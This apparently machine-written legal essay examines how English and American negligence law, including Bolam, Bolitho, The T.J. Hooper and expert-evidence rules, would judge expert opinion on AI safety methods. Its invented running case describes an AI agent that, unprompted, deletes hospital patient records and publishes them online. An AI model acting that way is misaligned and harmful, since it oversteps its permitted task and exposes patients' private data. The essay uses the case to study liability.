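# Identifying Responsible Bodies of Expert Opinion on AI Safety Methods

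## The legal question and a worked case

In English negligence law, a responsible body of opinion is a group of competent practitioners whose acceptance of a practice can show that a person who followed it was not careless. Judges developed the idea in medical cases. It could now apply in lawsuits over artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers disagree about the methods companies use to make AI systems safe. When a system causes harm and the victim sues, the company may answer that respected experts approve of the methods it used. A court must then decide which experts count, whether they form a body of opinion that the law should respect, and how far to trust experts who are employed by the company or funded by a donor with strong views about AI.

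Most of the law on these points comes from disputes over hospitals, ships and cars. England and the United States differ in how far a profession's own opinion can excuse its members and in their rules for admitting expert testimony.

### Negligence and breach of duty

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay compensation for harm they cause by carelessness. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that the defendant must have owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to meet the required standard of care, and so caused foreseeable harm. The standard is objective. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, given what people knew at the time. A defendant who honestly did his best can therefore still be in breach, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

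*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement published in July 2026, examines how this applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of lawyers. It does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but it is the fullest English treatment so far. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), its drafters think existing law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime.

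They are more cautious about developers. On Burges Salmon's reading, the maker of a narrowly targeted application is a likely defendant, but the maker of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) is an unlikely one in most circumstances, at least where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) relays an example about hospital scans, in which an application developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that its product was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. Causation may be even harder to establish. The Law Gazette reported that the drafters warned of "liability gaps" where a claimant has to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

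### The English rule in Bolam and its limit in Bolitho

In an ordinary negligence case, the judge compares the defendant with the ordinary person in the street. That comparison is little use when the defendant was exercising a special skill. Mr Justice McNair addressed this problem in his direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* describes the direction as widely accepted for professional negligence in every field.

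Mr Bolam suffered a serious fracture during electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for mental illness that passes an electric current through the brain. His doctor had not given him a relaxant drug. e-lawresources' *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee [1957] 1 WLR 583* explains that medical opinion on the drugs was divided because giving them carried a very small risk of death and withholding them carried a small risk of fractures. McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" with the relevant skill, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

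So a claimant cannot win merely by producing more experts, or better-known ones. In the later House of Lords case of *Maynard*, Lord Scarman said that a judge's preference for one side's experts is in itself "no basis for a conclusion of negligence".

The rule is still good law, and the UK Supreme Court applied it in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient who had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, which is inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest days later. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision, and the family lost. In the court's hypothetical example, a doctor considers ten possible treatments and judges only four reasonable. If a responsible body supports her decision to rule out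 the other six, she is not negligent for failing to mention them to the patient.

Critics complained for years that this let doctors set their own legal standard. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test” (1995)*, an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, urged judges to reassert their control over what a doctor's duty requires. Two years later the House of Lords took back some of that control in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A child in hospital had suffered brain damage after respiratory failure, and a doctor the nurses called had not come. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a defendant does not escape liability simply because several experts sincerely approve of what he did. The opinion must have a logical basis. Where the decision involved weighing risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts weighed them and reached "a defensible conclusion".

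Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that a judge will very seldom be right to reject a competent expert's genuine view as unreasonable, and the claim in *Bolitho* itself failed. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) likewise treats the power to reject expert opinion as one for rare occasions. In theory, though, a judge could use it to reject even a view that the whole profession holds.

A less famous limit on *Bolam* may matter more for AI: the test does not apply to questions of fact. In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, screeners had passed four cervical smears as negative, and the three women went on to develop cancer. Distinguished pathologists disagreed about whether the screeners had been careless. The judges broke the dispute into three questions: what was on the slides, whether a careful screener could have missed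 it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the slide negative. The first is a question of fact, which the trial judge must decide on the balance of probabilities even when the experts disagree. The court drew the same point from an earlier case about whooping-cough vaccine, where the existence of a respectable body of opinion that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage did not establish that it could.

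For AI, this means no body of expert opinion can settle what a developer's test logs contain or whether a given kind of training reduces a given kind of failure. Expert approval can only help determine what a careful developer could reasonably do given those facts.

English lawyers have begun to apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to AI, mostly to the people who use it. In *The evolving standard*, Vandercruyssen and Drawbell discuss solicitors, auditors and radiologists who rely on AI tools or refuse to. They note that the standard changes with technology, so a once acceptable method can become outdated, and that following a professional body's guidance helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success. Whether a company that builds AI counts as a professional for this purpose is a separate and contested question.

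### American law: schools of thought and industry custom

American courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care, so a patient has to show that the doctor departed from customary practice. Where doctors disagree, many states apply a "two schools of thought" doctrine, under which a doctor who follows one recognised and respected school is not negligent merely because experts from another would have acted differently. This closely resembles *Bolam*, though states vary in how large or how respected the school must be.

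Courts give other industries no such deference. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off the New Jersey coast and two of the barges sank. Weather forecasts were broadcast by radio twice a day, but the tugs' masters missed them because the only receivers on board were the masters' personal ones, which did not work. Only one tug line supplied radios, and the rest left the matter to their crews.

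Judge Learned Hand still held the tug owner liable. He wrote that common practice and reasonable prudence usually coincide, but that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new and available device, and "courts must in the end say what is required". A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and gave a tug protection it could not get any other way. Later courts have continued to treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as decisive. Go Syfert lists a 2013 decision in which a federal appeals court said the same of formal industry standards.

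Hand observed that the trade had no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. In that situation he was ready to say that the cautious owners "were right, and the others too slack". By the same reasoning, if a few AI companies run a test and the rest skip it, a court could hold the omission against those who skip it. Hand was also struck by four other tows that had received a milder forecast that morning and had taken shelter. He remarked that courts seldom hear from neutral experts who faced the same decision at the time and acted on their own judgement. A judge may therefore learn more from what other developers did before the lawsuit than from what their researchers say during it.

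### How expert evidence gets into court

A party can rely on an expert's testimony only if the court admits it. The oldest American test for admitting it comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man on trial for murder wanted to use the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court refused because the technique had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. Some states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, still use a version of this test. The judge must therefore decide which field's experts need to have accepted the method. For an AI safety method, that field might be the engineers at a handful of companies or the whole of computer science, and the choice may affect whether the method counts as generally accepted.

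In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with a broader inquiry in which general acceptance is one factor among several. The judge acts as gatekeeper and considers whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

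The governing text is now Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the party offering an expert to persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule-makers added this language in response to judges who had been leaving some of these points to the jury.

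In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on expert testimony in a case about a Tesla that struck a parked car with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, killing one person and injuring another. Each side tried to exclude the other's experts, and each succeeded only in part. The court described its task as checking qualifications, reliability and helpfulness. It said a judge may not exclude an expert because she finds the expert personally unconvincing, since cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper answers to "shaky but admissible" testimony. One of the plaintiffs' experts had conceded that she had no scientific study or empirical data to show that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Witnesses on AI safety can expect to be asked often for this kind of evidence.

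English civil courts handle expert evidence differently, partly because a judge nearly always sits without a jury. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules limits expert evidence to what the court reasonably needs, and a party must get the court's permission to call an expert or use an expert's report. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the side that pays. The court can order the parties to share one expert, or order rival experts to meet and record where they disagree. Where opinion on a question varies, the accompanying practice direction also requires experts to summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for their own view. That summary could be the most useful part of the report in a case about responsible opinion.

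### The methods on which the experts differ

An AI safety method is any technique for finding or reducing the harm that an AI system may do. The main ones are these:

- Safety training is further training of a model, with feedback from people or other models, so that it refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system misbehave.
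- A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, usually before release, of whether a model can do specified harmful things, such as break into a computer network.
- A propensity evaluation is a test of what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.
- Interpretability work is the study of a model's internal processes for clues to how it arrives at its outputs.
- Access control is the practice of limiting the files, tools and networks that a system can reach.
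- Monitoring is the checking of a system's actions in use, so that a person or a program can step in.
- Staged release is release to a small group first, with wider access as evidence of safety builds up.
- A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards.

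### The running case

The following case is invented, and so are all the people in it.

A developer builds an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer's own staff run dangerous-capability evaluations and put the agent through safety training. The developer is satisfied with the results and releases the agent. A hospital group gives it access to patient records for routine administrative work. Without being told to do either, the agent deletes the records and publishes copies of them online.

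The hospital group sues for negligence and says that no careful developer would have released the agent based on those tests. The developer replies that respected experts regard such tests as adequate. To focus on breach, we assume that the developer owed the hospital group a duty of care, that no contract term blocks the claim, and that better testing would have prevented the loss. In a real case, the developer would dispute each of these assumptions.

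The parties offer four witnesses between them:

- A is a safety researcher whom the developer employs and who holds shares in it.
- B is a university professor whose research money comes from a philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.
- C is an AI ethics scholar, who studies the harms that AI does to people now.
- D is an independent evaluator of AI models who has no doctorate and publishes in preprints (papers made public without peer review) and forum posts.

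The effect of the experts' evidence depends on which legal rule applies. Under *Bolam*, if A speaks for a responsible body of opinion, the developer may win even if B, C and D all think the release reckless, unless the judge finds A's reasoning illogical. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, A's testimony is only one piece of evidence about what reasonable care required.

A probably knows the tests better than anyone else in the courtroom, but will lose money if the developer loses the case. Should that financial interest bar A from testifying, or only make the judge more sceptical of A's evidence? If the others who approve of the tests work for rival companies that use the same ones, are they a body of opinion, or are they defending their industry's usual practices?

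B has no stake in the developer but depends on a funder with a definite view of how dangerous AI is. Is this the same kind of conflict of interest as A's shares? And does B speak for the whole field or for one camp within it?

C studies harms similar to the exposure of patient records. Does that make C an expert on whether the developer tested its agent properly, or only on how the failure affected patients?

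D may have run more evaluations than B and C together. How much should D's lack of a doctorate matter? Can writing that no journal has reviewed show what competent practitioners accept?

If all four are qualified and honest but still disagree, a judge would have to decide whether the field contains several responsible bodies of opinion or is too young to have formed one.

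## Whether AI developers are judged by the opinion of their peers

Expert approval of the developer's tests can end the case if the court applies the customary care standard, the deferential rule that covers doctors. Under the ordinary reasonable care standard from *The T.J. Hooper*, that approval is only evidence that the developer took reasonable care. A court therefore has to decide whether an AI developer counts as a professional before it can weigh that approval.

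### What a developer would gain and lose as a professional

In *AI Malpractice*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) explains that when an American court treats an occupation as a profession, the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the field, not whether those customs are sensible. The claimant usually needs expert testimony to prove what the customs are. In many states, a court will hear the claim only if the claimant also files a "certificate of merit" signed by a member of the profession.

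All of this helps a defendant, but professional status also has disadvantages. A professional cannot use a contract to disclaim liability for malpractice, so a developer whose terms of sale already limit what its customers can recover might be better off as an ordinary business. Customary care is also not always the more lenient standard. Choi points out that a profession may expect more of its members than a jury would in some respects and less in others.

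### The refusal to recognise computer malpractice

American courts have so far declined to treat software developers as professionals. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) reports that courts have "uniformly rejected" attempts to hold developers to a malpractice standard. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of computer malpractice. The judge did not think that technical complexity and importance to business were enough to justify greater liability. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), a federal court in Minnesota acknowledged that programmers commonly call themselves professionals, but found that their work lacks the usual marks of professional status.

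Programmers' organisations have not persuaded courts to treat programmers as professionals. The Association for Computing Machinery, which has over 100,000 members, adopted a new code of ethics in 2018, and its president described the code as a contract "among ourselves as professionals". As Choi notes, developers are free to call themselves professionals, but doing so gives them no special standing in tort law.

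These precedents do not fit an AI case perfectly, because the claimants wanted programmers classed as professionals in the hope of holding them to a stricter duty. An AI developer would want that status for the deference courts give professionals. A court could distinguish the earlier cases on that ground, but it would then have to explain why AI developers should receive this deference when other programmers have not been held to the stricter duty.

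### Choi's three conditions

Judges deciding whether an occupation is a profession tend to look for formal education, licences and a code of ethics. Choi thinks these are the wrong criteria. When courts first developed malpractice law, medicine and law had little prestige and much infighting, and their systems of education and ethics were still unsettled. Many occupations have since acquired all the outward signs of a profession without gaining the legal status.

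In his view, the nature of the work should decide the matter. He would apply the customary care standard when three conditions hold:

- Practitioners must exercise considerable judgement, because the science of the field is too uncertain to reduce to rules.
- Serious harm will sometimes follow even from competent work, because of that uncertainty.
- The occupation performs a vital service for society, even though it sometimes causes harm.

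Doctors are the clearest example of why courts defer to professional custom. Some patients die despite good treatment, and a jury that sees only the death may be too quick to blame the doctor. If juries did this often, people might lose faith in a service they need. Deference to custom protects the service while still letting courts punish incompetence. Courts can also stop deferring, as they did with architects and engineers, whom they now hold to ordinary reasonable care.

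This is Choi's own theory of what the malpractice cases have in common. A judge could accept all of it and still feel bound by the decisions on computer malpractice.

### Applying the conditions to AI modelling

On judgement, Choi finds AI modelling a closer case than conventional programming. Programmers write each line of a conventional program to do a particular job. An AI modeller chooses the model's structure, a learning algorithm and settings called hyperparameters, such as how much the model changes after each round of training. An automatic process then builds the model from the training data. No theory predicts which settings will work best, so modellers rely on trial and error, and some of them call the work an art.

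Yet in practice modellers choose from a fairly narrow range of options. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, comes with 30 formulas for deciding when an artificial neuron fires and 21 for penalising errors during training, but modellers use only a handful of them for any given kind of problem. Choi regards much of the data preparation as routine and thinks testing is more orderly than for conventional software. A modeller can hold back between a fifth and a half of the data, run the finished model on it and measure how often the answers are right. A conventional program may fail at any point in its code, and it has far too many paths to test them all. For these reasons he expects AI experts to agree on standards more readily than programmers have.

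Choi has little doubt that competent work will still cause harm, because a model is an approximation of the world and will sometimes be wrong. He sorts harms by whether they are accidental, intended or the result of foreseeable misuse, and by whether the model made an error or accurately reproduced something bad in society. The deletion of the hospital's records would be an accident caused by an error, which he says is the kind of harm computer scientists have studied most.

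Choi thought in 2024 that the developers' case failed on the vital-service condition. AI services were only starting to be widely used, and nobody suffered acute hardship without them. Few people could build advanced models. He cites a 2019 estimate of 22,000 highly trained specialists, or 300,000 people if broader technical teams are counted. A small group may agree on good practice more easily, but he took its size as a sign that society did not yet depend on its work. Several of the field's leading figures had also publicly called for a slowdown. Choi asks whether a court should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its most prominent members think it cannot.

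Choi concludes that courts should impose strict liability for now, making developers pay for the harm they cause even if nobody proves they were careless. He compares AI to early aviation. In 1938 the first *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a plane out of control could do serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Strict liability for flying became less common as flying became safer and more ordinary, and Choi expects AI to follow a similar course. Once AI is part of everyday life, he thinks courts should apply the professional standard to the parts of the work on which experts cannot agree, and ordinary reasonable care to the parts on which they can.

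If an American court followed the advice on strict liability, the hospital group would not need to prove a breach, and expert approval of the developer's tests would be no defence. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Its publications do not bind courts, but judges often rely on them, so a statement on strict liability or industry custom could influence this debate considerably.

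### How the premises look in 2026

Choi's claim that AI is inessential is already dated. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) refers to growing adoption across all areas of the economy. The Legal Statement's view that a professional may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI is stronger evidence against the claim, since it is hard to call a tool inessential if a careful professional has to use it. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who does without a system that could have detected a cancer.

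That example does not apply to every AI product. The agent in the running case did routine administrative work, which hospital staff can do themselves. Choi distinguishes services that are vital to society from those that are "merely profitable", and a court could reasonably apply this distinction to each product separately. The maker of the cancer-detection tool would then have a better claim to professional status than the maker of the agent.

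Choi's prediction that experts will converge is more doubtful. It rests largely on models that sort or predict things, where a tester can compare each answer with a known correct one. An agent that works on a computer for hours has no single correct output, and no tester can list in advance everything it might do wrong. Choi himself acknowledges that generative systems are much harder to validate, and that models often perform worse in use than in tests and can behave strangely when attacked. Agreement on how to train a model also would not settle when it is safe to release, and researchers still disagree about that.

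Under Choi's theory, a developer's claim that its peers should judge it grows stronger as experts disagree more about safety. A company could therefore benefit in court from a dispute that its own researchers help to prolong.

The hospital group could fairly reply that its complaint is about the decision to release the agent, whereas Choi examined how modellers choose settings, handle data and run tests. The company's managers may have considered revenue and competitors as well as test results when they decided to release it. Even a court that deferred to engineers on how to run an evaluation would have much less reason to defer to the company on whether the results justified a launch.

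### Creating a profession on purpose

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes establishing an AI profession rather than waiting for the courts to recognise one. She argues that many AI harms begin with engineers who either do not know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write technical standards for particular uses and discipline its own members. She aims to shift control over design from companies to engineers who owe a duty to the public.

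Such a scheme would make a court's task easier by providing a list of members and written standards. It would also give engineers a strong reason to refuse unsafe orders, since they could lose their licences. But Sharma is proposing a reform, so her argument does not help a developer who claims professional status today. Choi would add that a licence does not make an occupation a profession for malpractice purposes, and that an occupation should not be excluded for lacking one.

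Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of ordinary negligence as the law for developing and releasing foundation models. He observes that there is little regulation of these models before release, so the common law of torts is the main legal constraint on their developers. Given the decisions on computer malpractice, ordinary negligence is also the standard an American court is most likely to apply if the hospital group sues for carelessness.

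### The position in England

An English developer has an easier argument for professional treatment, because *Bolam* applies to anyone exercising a special skill, not just to members of a fixed list of professions. Building and testing an advanced AI model takes special skill. It is harder to say whether the developer's decision to release the agent was an exercise of that skill or a business decision.

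A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Legal Statement keeps the English distinction between professionals and other defendants. The professionals discussed are mostly people who use AI. For example, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* mentions doctors, lawyers, auditors and architects. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) also concludes that *Bolam* still applies, but it is discussing clinical negligence.

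Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the drafters as saying that whether a professional should have used AI will depend on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals in the field do. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, a summary of the earlier draft, lists factors relevant to the standard of care more generally: the quality of the data, the development and testing processes, the design of the guardrails, and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. A judge applying these factors would examine the developer's choices directly, with help from experts and industry guidance. This looks more like ordinary reasonable care than deference to a profession.

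On developers' duties, the drafters treat third-party misuse very differently from harm that a system causes on its own. They think a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it but didn't. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. They compare the developer of such a system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage.

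When an AI system causes harm while acting autonomously, the drafters consider it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This passage, which Pinsent Masons quotes, is the closest to the running case, because no outsider misused the hospital's agent. The experts would also have to answer a different question, whether anyone could have foreseen an agent deleting and publishing records without instructions. The developer would want them to say no, but would struggle to argue this if its own staff had seen the agent do anything similar in testing.

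The drafters also suggest that a developer who issues updates for known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. That could discourage companies from fixing their products. A&O Shearman thinks this danger is small, because a developer who fails to issue a needed update makes an accident more likely and may also be in breach if it owes a duty even without issuing updates.

Choi's proposal for strict liability has little support in current English law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for certain defective products even when they are not at fault, but A&O Shearman reports the drafters' view that it will generally cover AI only as part of a physical object. The hospital's agent is pure software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats such software.

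The Legal Statement is not binding, but a court with few AI cases to draw on will probably take it seriously. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### The running case under each standard

Suppose an American court treats the developer as a professional. The hospital group must prove what developers customarily do before releasing an agent, and that this developer did less. If A, the company's researcher, shows that rival companies also rely on dangerous-capability evaluations by their own staff followed by safety training, the developer should win. The jury is not allowed to condemn the custom, even if B, the professor, believes that the whole industry tests too little. D, an independent evaluator,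 would be more useful to the hospital group because D may know of developers who routinely do more. In a state that requires a certificate of merit, the group would also need a member of the profession to sign one, and the court might have to decide whether B or D qualifies.

Under ordinary reasonable care, the jury can consider whether the custom is good enough. The developer tested what its agent was able to do, but the harm came from something the agent did without being asked, so the jury could consider what it would have cost to run a propensity evaluation or to stop the agent from deleting records without a person's approval. If either precaution was cheap and would probably have worked, the developer could lose even though no other company took it, just as the tug owner lost over the radios. B's criticism of the industry would now be relevant, as would evidence from C, the AI ethics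 scholar, about how badly publishing medical records can hurt patients. A's evidence would still carry some weight, because the hospital group would have to explain why so many competent developers thought the same tests sufficient.

A&O Shearman suggests that the extensive safeguards of most established foundation-model providers may show that they met the standard of care in England. The developer would say the same of its evaluations and safety training. But safeguards against one danger do not show that a developer took care to prevent another. If the experts who approve of the tests never considered that the agent might delete records unprompted, their opinion can be challenged even under *Bolam*, because *Bolitho* requires them to have weighed the relevant risks. An English judge who accepted that challenge could find a breach without deciding whether AI developers are professionals.

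## What makes a group of experts a responsible body

Where *Bolam* or the schools-of-thought doctrine applies, the developer must still show that the people who approve of its tests form a group that courts will recognize. No statute defines such a group. Judges have developed the criteria case by case, mostly in disputes about surgery. American courts have faced a similar question when deciding whose acceptance makes a scientific technique admissible.

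### How many experts it takes

The main English case on how many experts a responsible body needs is *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995). A woman suffered severe pain after a spinal operation, and her surgeon operated again to find out whether something was pressing on a nerve root, although neither her symptoms nor her scans clearly pointed to that. She sued, and argued on appeal that the surgeon's experts spoke for a tiny and unrepresentative group. The Court of Appeal ruled against her. According to Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, the judges held that whether a group is a responsible body depends on its members' reputation and expertise, and that the group can be small.

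PHG Foundation's *Legislation to encourage medical innovation in healthcare* (2014) puts the number of spinal sub-specialists in the whole country at eleven. Commentators often compare them with a thousand or more surgeons in the wider specialties, which is slightly misleading. Only some of the eleven gave evidence, so nobody showed that all of them would have operated. The proportion also depends on the comparison group, since eleven surgeons are about 1% of a thousand but all of the country's spinal specialists. Medical Law Reports' *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995) records that one issue in the appeal was whether spinal surgery had become a sub-speciality with its own standards. If it has, a practice that looks eccentric to surgeons in general may be normal in its own field.

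If only a dozen people in England designed release tests for AI agents, they could still be a responsible body under *De Freitas*. APIL, an association of injury lawyers who act for claimants, goes further and says that three people might be enough, or even fewer, if there is evidence of research. But APIL was arguing that existing law leaves doctors free to innovate, so it had a reason to describe the threshold as low.

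The surgeon in *De Freitas* won even though the trial judge found that he had falsified his operation notes and lied on oath. The courts thought the decision to operate was justified regardless of the notes. A developer that falsified its test logs would be in a worse position, because its decision to release the agent depended on the test results.

In Pennsylvania, the number of experts does matter. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient sued over a surgeon's use of a tourniquet to keep blood out of the operating area. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Jones v. Chidester*, the trial judge told the jury to look for a "reputable and respected" body of experts, while the patient said the law required a "considerable number". The state's Supreme Court had approved both phrases in earlier cases. It combined them in *Jones*, ruling that a doctor must have followed a treatment advocated by a considerable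 number of recognised and respected professionals in his area of expertise, and ordered a new trial.

The court refused to say how many professionals make a considerable number. The defendant has to prove that the second school exists, but the court said this should not be difficult. Once an expert gives factual reasons for thinking that enough professionals agree, the jury decides whether there are two legitimate schools. The dozen evaluators might therefore be enough for an English judge but too few for a Philadelphia jury.

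Even near-universal support does not guarantee that a body of experts is responsible. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *2002 SGCA 25* (2002), better known as *Khoo James v Gunapathy*, describes a Hong Kong case in which almost every solicitor handed over mortgage money in return for the other side's promise to send the signed documents later. A dishonest solicitor ran off with the money. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that the practice was negligent even though it was so common. The Singapore judges warned against treating medical opinion in the same way, because judges understand legal practice much better than medicine. On that reasoning, a judge might be more reluctant to reject a technical view about how to test an AI model than a view about obvious precautions, such as backing up patient records.

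### Practising a method and studying it

Some people who approve of a method have never used it. In *Tesauro v. Perrige* (1994), a Pennsylvania oral surgeon had injected alcohol near the socket of an extracted tooth, and the patient suffered nerve damage. The surgeon's two experts had never given such an injection for that condition or taught anyone to do so, and support for the treatment came largely from a 1975 textbook and a manual from around 1960. The court held that this evidence did not establish a school of thought.

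Four years later, in *Gala v. Hamilton* (FindLaw), the state's Supreme Court explained that the experts' lack of personal experience had been decisive. *Gala* concerned two surgeons who used local anaesthetic while removing a benign tumour from a nerve in a patient's neck. Nobody could find any medical literature on which anaesthetic to use for the operation, but the court held that expert testimony was enough. One defence expert had removed many neck masses under local anaesthetic, and the court did not require experience with a tumour on that nerve. So an evaluator who had tested many chatbots before release might count as a practitioner in a case about an AI agent, provided the work was similar enough.

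English judges also value recent practical experience. In *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), Mr Justice Green gave particular weight to long experience in the National Health Service and warned that an expert who retired years ago may have lost touch with working conditions. He thought a responsible expert avoids extreme positions and concedes points when appropriate. The Expert Witness Institute notes that a 2023 judgment on spinal surgery, *Shally v Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust*, quotes his guidance.

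But if only experts who had used a method counted, nobody could be the first to use it. *Simms v Simms* (2002) concerned two young patients with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Doctors wanted to try a treatment that nobody had tested on humans. According to AvMA's *Medical Innovation Bill Briefing* (2014), the judge asked whether a responsible body of professional opinion supported the treatment and found that one did, although none of its members could have used it on patients. However, the patients had no alternative, and their families sought the court's approval in advance. Neither is true of a company that releases an AI office assistant after an untried test.

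Experts can also practise a method without accepting it. In *Bradfield-Kay v Cope*, both sides agreed that other surgeons performed the operation as the defendant had. TheWIRH's *Bradfield-Kay v Cope [2019] EWHC 3881 (QBD)* (2020) reports that the judge did not regard this as enough for a *Bolam* defence. McNair's direction protects a practice that the body accepts "as proper", and people may take shortcuts that they would not defend. If ten companies skip a test because they are short of time, that does not show that their engineers think skipping it is safe.

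For AI safety methods, the best supporting body would include people who have run the tests and people who have studied whether those tests work. A professor like B, who has never had to approve a release, could still know more than the company's engineers about whether a clean result is evidence of safety.

### Agreeing on a method or only on a conclusion

Suppose three experts say the developer was right to release its agent. The first thinks its dangerous-capability evaluations were thorough. The second thinks today's agents are too weak to do serious damage and would have released this one without any tests. The third thinks the hospital's access controls made further testing unnecessary. All three consider the release reasonable, but only the first approves of the tests as a way of making the agent safe.

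A court should be reluctant to count all three as supporters of the tests. *Bolam* requires experts to accept the practice, and the other two would have reached the same conclusion if the developer had done something quite different. Their evidence may support an argument that the release was safe for other reasons, but the developer would then have to show that responsible opinion supports that argument too.

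Experts can form a responsible body without agreeing on every detail. In *Khoo James*, doctors had treated a nodule in a patient's brain with a concentrated dose of radiation, believing it was a tumour. The trial judge decided it was a scar. All the defence experts thought it was a growing tumour, but their measurements ranged from 14 to 19 millimetres and they relied on different evidence. A radiologist pointed to the nodule's brightness on the scans, and a cancer specialist to a collection of cases in which similar tumours had killed people. The Court of Appeal ruled for the doctors, holding that it was enough for the experts to support the same diagnosis for logical reasons.

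The Singapore judges added two requirements derived from *Bolitho*. An expert's opinion must be internally consistent and must not contradict known facts. They gave the example of a doctor who supports a treatment but admits that he would have done the opposite in the same situation. The hospital group's lawyers could look for a similar inconsistency when questioning an expert from a rival AI company. If she says the developer's tests were adequate but her own company also runs propensity evaluations on its agents, she will have to explain the difference.

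The dissenting judges in *Gala* wanted a school to be more than "a spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". They would have required a written body of teaching that its members had adopted. The majority did not require this, and under its approach, researchers from opposing camps on AI risk could belong to the same body for one test and to different bodies for another.

### The problem of the relevant field

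Any question about the size of a group of experts depends on how the field is defined, and so does the result of the *Frye* test. A court that counts only people who use a technique will nearly always find acceptance, because those who reject the technique do not use it. If the court counts every scientist instead, even an excellent new method will fail, because most scientists will never have heard of it.

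Lie detector cases show the difference between knowing how to use a method and being able to assess the theory behind it. The *Frye* court looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists rather than among operators of the device. In *United States v. Alexander* (1975), a federal appeals court likewise thought that neurologists, psychiatrists and physiologists could help judges assess the theory behind the polygraph, since examiners often lacked training in those sciences. An examiner can describe how to conduct the test, but whether lying produces a distinctive bodily response is a question for people who study the body and the mind. Michigan's Supreme Court took a different approach in *People v. Barbara* (1977), requiring proof of acceptance from disinterested experts.

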